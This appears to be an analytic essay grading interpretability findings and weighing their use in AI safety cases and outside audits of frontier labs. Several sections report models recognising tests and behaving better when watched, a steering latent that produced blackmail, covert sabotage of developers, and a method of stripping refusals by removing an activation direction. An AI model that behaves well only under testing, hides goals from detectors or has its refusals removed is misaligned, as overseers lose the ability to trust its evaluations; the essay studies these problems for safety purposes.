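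The team built an attribution graph from transcoders with 30 million latents and sorted the important latents into groups by hand. One path in the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and then, together with a group for "capital", to Austin. Another ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes.

The researchers fixed the groups and labels before testing the path on the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the "say a capital" latents largely unaffected. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents they had found with a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

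Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the question about Dallas, their attribution method selected 257 neurons. They sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, which matched the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, which had only two neurons, made the model name other states' capitals. Steering a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

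| | Lindsey and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (open) |
| Units | Transcoder latents | Neurons |
| Source of labels | Researchers reading example texts | Descriptions written by a language model |
| Grouping of units | By hand | By hand, with the earlier groups known |
| Attention patterns during tracing | Held fixed | Held fixed |
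| Most informative intervention | Swapping Texas for California | Suppressing the Texas neurons |

The second study mainly rules out the possibility that the Texas group is a product of transcoder training.

The agreement between the two studies does much less to rule out errors they share. Both held the attention patterns fixed while tracing, which can hide steps. Arora and colleagues also knew which groups of neurons to look for. Among 257 neurons that matter for a question about a state capital, a reader would probably find some for "state" and "capital" however the model worked, because both words are in the prompt. "Texas" is not in the prompt, but "Dallas" might activate neurons for "Texas" in any sentence, whether or not the model needs them to answer.

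The interventions are therefore better evidence than the matching labels. But Arora and colleagues could choose a different steering strength for each group, between −4 and 4 times the normal activations, which makes it easier to change the answer. A useful comparison would be how often random groups drawn from the 257 produce the predicted kind of answer when their steering strengths can be chosen in the same way.

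These two tools examined different models, whereas Richard Skaer's two microscopes showed the same piece of the same cell. If Llama had relied entirely on a memorised shortcut, Lindsey and colleagues could still have been right about Haiku. The agreement supports a general claim about how language models answer such questions, but only indirectly supports claims about particular latents in Haiku. To compare the tools, researchers would have to run both on the same model, which they could do with Llama.

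The agreement supports a moderate grade for the claim that both models represent the state internally and that changing this representation changes which capital they name. It does not show that the 23 neurons are the whole circuit or that the models answer most multi-step questions this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

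### Refusal, emotion and being tested

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction governs refusal in 13 open chat models. They found the direction by subtracting each model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Other people have since used the method to strip refusals from many open models, so the direction almost certainly affects refusal.

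The claim that a single direction controls refusal has not held up. It was based on the difference between two average activations, which is always one direction, however many the model uses, so this method could not have revealed a second. In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues searched by optimisation instead and found several directions that control refusal, as well as cone-shaped regions of them. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that a low-dimensional part of activation space strongly influences refusal.

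Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts, such as desperation, and that steering with them changes the model's behaviour. The claim that holds up is that some directions associated with emotion words can influence what this model does. This does not show whether the model feels anything. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 because its weights are not public. Labels such as "desperation" also call for caution, because only one of the desperation latents in Claude Haiku 4.5 produced blackmail.

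Claims that models internally represent being tested should also be graded as provisional. Natural language autoencoders suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. But tests often have a recognisable style, and a tool that separates test prompts from real ones may be detecting only that style. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed representations related to being tested, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that these representations can affect behaviour, but they might represent something broader than "this is a test", such as "this situation looks artificial".

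### Claims that hold up poorly

Three common inferences do much worse than any of these findings.

The claim that an individual sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent is a unit the model uses has to be tested for each latent by intervening on it. Many latents do not reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed, and latents with similar labels can have quite different effects.

More than one circuit can reproduce a model's behavior on a task, but researchers also tend to write as if the circuit they discovered were the only one. Zhang and colleagues tested four circuits for the Mary and John task (indirect object identification). One was the original set of 26 heads, and the others ranged from about 260 to 6,498 connections. Under the same kind of ablation, each matched at least 97% of GPT-2's correct answers.

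The third inference is that if a probe can read a property from a model's activations, the model uses that property. Quirke gave Qwen problems of the form (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c, and could easily read from its activations whether the first step was addition or subtraction. Adding the corresponding direction disturbed the output but did not make the model switch operations.

### The grades

| Claim | Grade | Main reasons |
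|---|---|---|
| Many language models have heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token | Strong | Beats random heads; ablation and changed architecture agree; many teams and models |
| Induction heads drive few-shot learning in larger models | Weak | Ablating them does little once researchers spare function-vector heads |
| Name-copying and inhibiting heads do most of the work when GPT-2 small gets the Mary and John task right | Moderate | Survives interventions by several teams; location and size depend on settings |
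| The 26 heads are the complete circuit | Weak | They miss about 85% of the model's errors |
| Small networks represent numbers as waves when they learn modular addition | Strong | Found in several architectures, by several teams, across many training runs |
| These networks all use nearly the same algorithm | Moderate | Hundreds of networks and a successful prediction, but mostly one team |
| A low-dimensional part of activation space influences refusal | Strong | Interventions work in many open models; averaging and optimisation agree |
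| Refusal depends on a single direction | Weak | The original method could only ever return one |
| Two models represent the state when they go from a city to its capital | Moderate | Latents and neurons agree, and interventions work; shared question and fixed attention patterns |
| Emotion concepts influence Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Provisional | Interventions work, but the model is closed |
| Representations of being tested influence behaviour | Provisional | Some interventions work; the style of the prompts may explain part of it |
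| An SAE latent is a unit the model uses | Weak as a general rule | Many latents change with the seed |
| A discovered circuit is the only one | Weak | Several circuits pass the same tests |
| The model uses any property that a probe can read | Weak | Readable directions often fail to change the answer |

### Coarse claims and fine ones

The table covers only a few famous findings, so any pattern in it is tentative. In most of them, though, a coarse description held up better than a detailed one. The name-copying heads hold up better than the exact boundary of their circuit, and the claim that a region controls refusal holds up better than the claim that a single direction does. SAEs trained on artificial data found the same plane with every seed but divided it differently each time. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on proteins, where changing the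 altered inputs used for comparison produced circuits of different sizes with a shared core.

Some of this advantage arises only because vague claims are easier to agree on. In Mahale's results, making the claim vaguer reduced disagreement more for random sets of connections than for real circuits. Among circuits of equal size, dropping the description of how widely the circuit was spread, and keeping only the layers, reduced disagreement from 27.5% to 27.1%. For random sets of connections, the same change reduced it from 42% to 38%.

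Fine-grained claims can also hold up. Researchers can say what nearly every neuron in a modular addition network does, and one neuron in Llama had a consistent effect across dozens of questions about capitals. Both findings concern the network's own neurons rather than units from a second network that the researchers had trained. Researchers studying modular addition could also work out the mathematics of the task and train as many networks as they liked, which nobody can do with a frontier language model.

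A coarse claim can still fail if it covers too much. "Induction heads drive in-context learning" gives little detail about the mechanism, but it covers every task and model size, and it failed on few-shot learning in larger models. The claims that held up best specified a rough part of the network, a particular behaviour, and the models tested.

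## Using interpretability findings in a safety case

A developer who wants to release a model has to argue that it is safe enough, and may use interpretability findings in the argument. Companies in other safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

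### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a company wants a model to write code for its own staff. The claim is that the model will not secretly put security holes in the code. The evidence is that reviewers found none in 10,000 test tasks. The argument linking the evidence to the claim is that the test tasks resemble the real ones, the reviewers would have noticed a hole, and the model behaves the same way outside a test. If any of these is wrong, the claim may be false even though the evidence is accurate.

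Exam designers follow a similar discipline. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes the approach of the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who asks testers to list every inference from a score to its proposed interpretation and use, along with the assumptions behind each one. More ambitious interpretations need more evidence. The paper also raises the concern that a result can lose its original limits when it is repeated in another document. "A probe separated our test prompts from our ordinary prompts 94% of the time" could easily become "we can tell when the model thinks it is in a test" in a summary for executives.

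An internal finding can enter the company's argument in four ways:

- Presence: researchers find that the model represents whether anyone will review its code. This would cast doubt on the assumption that it behaves the same way outside a test.
- Absence: they look for a hidden aim of sabotaging the code and find none.
- Explanation: they find out whether the model passed the tests because it generally writes safe code or because it recognised them as tests.
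- Prediction: they work out what would trigger sabotage and name a situation that nobody has tried, and someone tries it.

### Two Claude models

Anthropic needed an explanation of this kind before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model did well in tests for misbehaviour, but it sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

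Recognising tests therefore probably accounted for part of the model's good scores, and the scores overstated how well it would behave in use. This does not show that the model was dangerous or that the scores were worthless. A careful safety case would use the higher rates of misbehaviour in the rest of its argument.

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, concluded from this work that simple steering had been more effective than complicated techniques (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). His team has given up trying to understand models completely and now works on tasks with measurable results that connect to a particular safety goal.

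Anthropic's natural language autoencoders provided evidence of presence in 2026, when they suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. A developer who read only the model's written reasoning would have underestimated how often this happened. Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an unredacted version.

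In both cases, the internal evidence changed how strong a conclusion the behavioural tests could support. That evidence alone could not have justified calling either model safe.

### One layer among several

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues against his earlier view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. That view rests on the idea that a deceptive model can give the answers its testers want, but should have more trouble faking its internal computation. Nanda objects that people judge interpretability more leniently than behavioural tests, even though its tools also make errors and their users can't be sure they haven't missed something. He does not expect current research to make any method highly reliable for superintelligent systems, but he still thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one of several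 layers of defence.

Nanda's standard is something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A safety case for one current model in one setting may only need to meet a much lower standard, so his conclusion doesn't rule out using interpretability in such a case.

Adding layers of evidence also helps only if the layers don't all miss the same models. If a behavioural test and an internal tool each miss 10% of dangerous models, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same models. They may miss the same models because a model that recognises a test might not plan anything harmful during it, leaving no plan for a tool that reads its activations to find. To catch such a model, researchers would also have to run the tool during ordinary use.

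### Evidence that persuades other people

Suppose a probe for deception becomes more active whenever researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that such a result would persuade the relevant people to do anything expensive, such as withdrawing the model, even if the probe had good theoretical and experimental support. It thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

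Interpretability tools can still help produce that kind of evidence. They might lead testers to a prompt on which the model does something plainly terrible. Redwood Research warns against searching too hard, though, because enough effort might make any model look bad. It also makes an exception for internal reasoning that looks malign and reliably predicts what the model does.

Some uses of interpretability findings require less persuasion. Employees who are convinced by the evidence could tighten the safeguards around the model. Companies could also commit in advance to how they will respond if a specified tool gives a specified result, perhaps in a contract that works like a bet between people more worried about misalignment and people less worried. This seems the best answer to the problem, because people would argue about the tool before they knew the result.

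One reader replied that interpretability researchers should take the essay as a challenge to explain their work better. Another questioned the hope expressed in the essay that developers could train models against a detector, since the models might learn to hide their misalignment from it.

### Licensing a use or explaining a model

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that internal evidence is useful but argue that it should not determine whether a model may be deployed. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains reach decisions. They rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw permission. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI, with separate permission for each use, because a model that does well at one task can do badly at a similar one. In an experiment they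 cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond its abilities.

They score a deployment 1 or 0 on each of six properties: a defined scope, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

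$$VC_{\min} = \min(v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_6)$$

A company with excellent interpretability results and no monitoring plan therefore scores 0.

This approach suits medicine and lending, where many errors eventually come to light and the people affected can complain. It suits covert sabotage less well, because monitoring and withdrawal work only after somebody has noticed a problem, and some harms cannot be undone. Surgeons also rarely behave well only during their exams, but a model might, and Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that models can often recognise tests. They cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. This means that, given a random transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

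Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explaining a model can be a way of evaluating it, provided that the explanation is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, a model translates an English sentence about a doctor whose gender isn't given into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. Researchers find a neuron that controls the choice. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is guessing gender from profession, or it might detect men, in which case the model isn't. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, but they could by using sentences about male nurses. Once they know, they can look for bias in a single translation instead of comparing many.

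Lee and colleagues think many current methods fall short of this standard. In one case they cite, researchers found a latent for refusal using chat transcripts, and it did not carry over to ordinary web text. A safety case that relied on that latent would have to be limited to chat.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Lee and colleagues set a standard for the evidence and Konrad and colleagues set one for the decision to deploy. Even if an explanation of a model is correct and well tested, deploying the model could still be irresponsible if nobody would notice when it changed.

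### Why absence is harder to show

Researchers can show that a model has a hidden goal by finding it once, but to show that it has none, they need good reason to think they would have found one if it existed.

Developers often want to make claims of the second kind. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists four of OpenAI's claims that are being examined by Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Three are about absence: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, strong tests do not elicit subversion, and models have not attempted it during internal use. The fourth is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The claim that no model has attempted subversion is only as reliable as the methods for detecting attempts.

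Suppose researchers plant a hidden goal in each of 30 models, and a tool finds all 30. If the tool misses a share m of such goals, the probability that it finds 30 in a row is (1 − m)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

A tool that misses nearly 10% of planted goals would still find all 30 in a test about one time in twenty, so a perfect score does not rule out a miss rate that high with 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. The trials also have to be independent. If the researchers planted all the goals with the same recipe, a tool might find all of them for one shared reason.

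Suppose that 5% of models like the one under study have a hidden goal, and that the tool misses 10% of these goals and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. Among 1,000 such models, 50 have a hidden goal and 950 don't. The tool raises an alarm on 45 of the 50 and on 95 of the 950. It raises no alarm on the other 860, 5 of which have a hidden goal. The absence of an alarm therefore reduces the probability of a hidden goal from 5% to about 0.6%.

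That calculation assumes that real goals are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find, the result changes a good deal:

| Share of real goals the tool misses | Probability of a goal after no alarm | Probability of a goal after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the tool raises an alarm on 10% of models that have a goal and 10% of models that don't, so its result is no evidence either way.

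A developer will rarely know which row applies. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the tool misses 10% of real goals and a 30% chance that it misses 90%. The average miss rate is then 34%, and if the tool finds nothing, the probability that the model has such a goal is 1.9%. If further tests showed that the tool misses practically no planted goals, only the 10% rate would fall to zero, and the probability would still be 1.6%. The developer should then stop testing the tool on more planted goals of the same kind and find out whether real goals resemble the planted ones.

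Researchers could also show absence by understanding the model more completely. If they could explain 99.9% of its computation, they might run only the explained part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Current tools are far from this, since a model can perform much worse without the parts of its activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. The exact activation values in the explained part might also carry information that nobody had noticed.

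In this example, an alarm raises the probability of a hidden goal to 32% at most, so Redwood Research is probably right that it would not convince a sceptic that the model is misaligned. But in a safety case the developer has to show that the model is safe, and a developer who cannot explain the alarm, and so cannot lower that probability, has not done that.

### What would count as independent confirmation

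How much confirmation a finding needs depends on how it is used. A team that uses a finding to decide where to test next can accept a lot of uncertainty. A company that relies on the finding to skip a test, or to dismiss a worrying result, should meet most or all of the requirements below. The right-hand column applies each requirement to the claim that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

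| Requirement | What it guards against | What researchers would do for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction fixed in advance | Choosing whichever analysis worked | Write down which direction they will suppress, how strongly, and how much misbehaviour should increase |
| Known error rates | A tool that misses cases or raises false alarms | Try the method on models trained to behave well only in tests, and on models that recognise tests but behave the same anyway |
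| A null comparison | The effects of disturbing the model in any way at all | Suppress random directions, and directions for unrelated concepts, equally strongly |
| A second method with different assumptions | A fault in the first method | Leave the activations alone and remove the signs of a test from the prompts |
| Fresh data | A direction that fits only one style of prompt | Use scenarios from people who have not seen the earlier ones |
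| A separate team with its own access | Shared code, expectations and incentives | Have another organisation look for its own direction in the same model |
| A behavioural consequence | An internal difference that changes nothing | Check whether the model misbehaves more in real use, where signs of a test are rarer |

A regulator could add Mahale's requirement that most of the defensible analyses agree.

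It is much harder to show that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test than to show that this is part of the reason. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of test scenarios. Suppressing random directions raises this to 2%, and suppressing the direction that represents being in a test raises it to 8%. Recognising the test then seems to prevent some misbehaviour, but the evidence doesn't support "only", because the model still behaves well 92% of the time with that direction suppressed.

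Even the 8% could be too low, because the model may still recognise some of the tests in another way. It could also be too high if the direction represents a general wariness of odd requests, which would reduce misbehaviour in real use too. Rewriting the prompts to look like ordinary work would provide a check that does not depend on the direction. If the rewritten prompts also produced misbehaviour in about 8% of cases, both errors would be less likely.

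Anthropic has reported how an intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 affected the model's behaviour in tests. A separate team would need access to the model's activations to repeat the intervention, and Anthropic decides who gets that access.

### Levels of outside audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an outside audit can justify. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception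 by the company, but Brundage and colleagues thought that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. An audit's conclusions should lapse when their assumptions stop being true. Further training would be an obvious reason for interpretability findings to lapse, because a direction found in one version of a model may do something else in the next.

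METR had a pilot under way the following month. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

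### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the leading companies promised to let outside assessors work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might help. Outsiders usually tested only the finished model, but serious problems can arise earlier, and a finished model may recognise the tests. Access during training should particularly help interpretability researchers. Auditors looking for planted behaviours can often compare the model with an earlier version that lacks them. Versions saved during ordinary training might allow the same comparison for behaviours that nobody planted.

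Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. This suits the structure of a safety case because readers can see which step of the argument each assessor has checked.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

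Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR could not be a real check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development. The assessment raised concern in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So METR can publish uncomfortable findings about Anthropic, but this does not answer the objection that Anthropic can revoke its authority.

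On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

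Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is not taking payment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings.

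Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, as long as the published report still describes the original problem.

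### Limits on publication

Restrictions on publishing reduce what a reader can learn from a favourable report. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's model has a serious problem, and that the assessors would find such a problem 80% of the time. If they publish everything they find, a report that mentions no serious problem lowers the probability of one from 20% to about 5%. If the company keeps half of the serious problems they find out of the report, the same report lowers it only to about 13%.

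Assessors can make up for much of this loss by stating what they could not publish or examine. Apollo Research can explain how redactions affected its conclusions and say when OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. A reader who knows that OpenAI withheld evidence on a question can treat that question as open. Transluce would have to stay silent about OpenAI's internal-only models whatever it found, so the public will learn nothing from its silence about them.

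### Assessors who make the tools

Goodfire will examine the internals of OpenAI's models with its own platform. Its researchers probably know the platform's weaknesses better than most people. But they may share the assumptions behind it, and a finding that it works well would help Goodfire. Mowshowitz adds that the main audience for Goodfire's assessment is OpenAI's own researchers, and he thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

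Transluce also builds tools for studying AI behaviour, and may use some of them in its pilot. Anthropic is even less independent when it uses its natural language autoencoders on Claude, because it made both the model and the tool, and wrote the assessment.

The findings are still worth keeping, since hardly anyone else can run these tools on these models. Goodfire could use its analysis to predict what an OpenAI model will do in situations nobody has tried, and give the predictions to METR or Apollo Research before either runs the tests. Goodfire's tools would have no effect on the test results.
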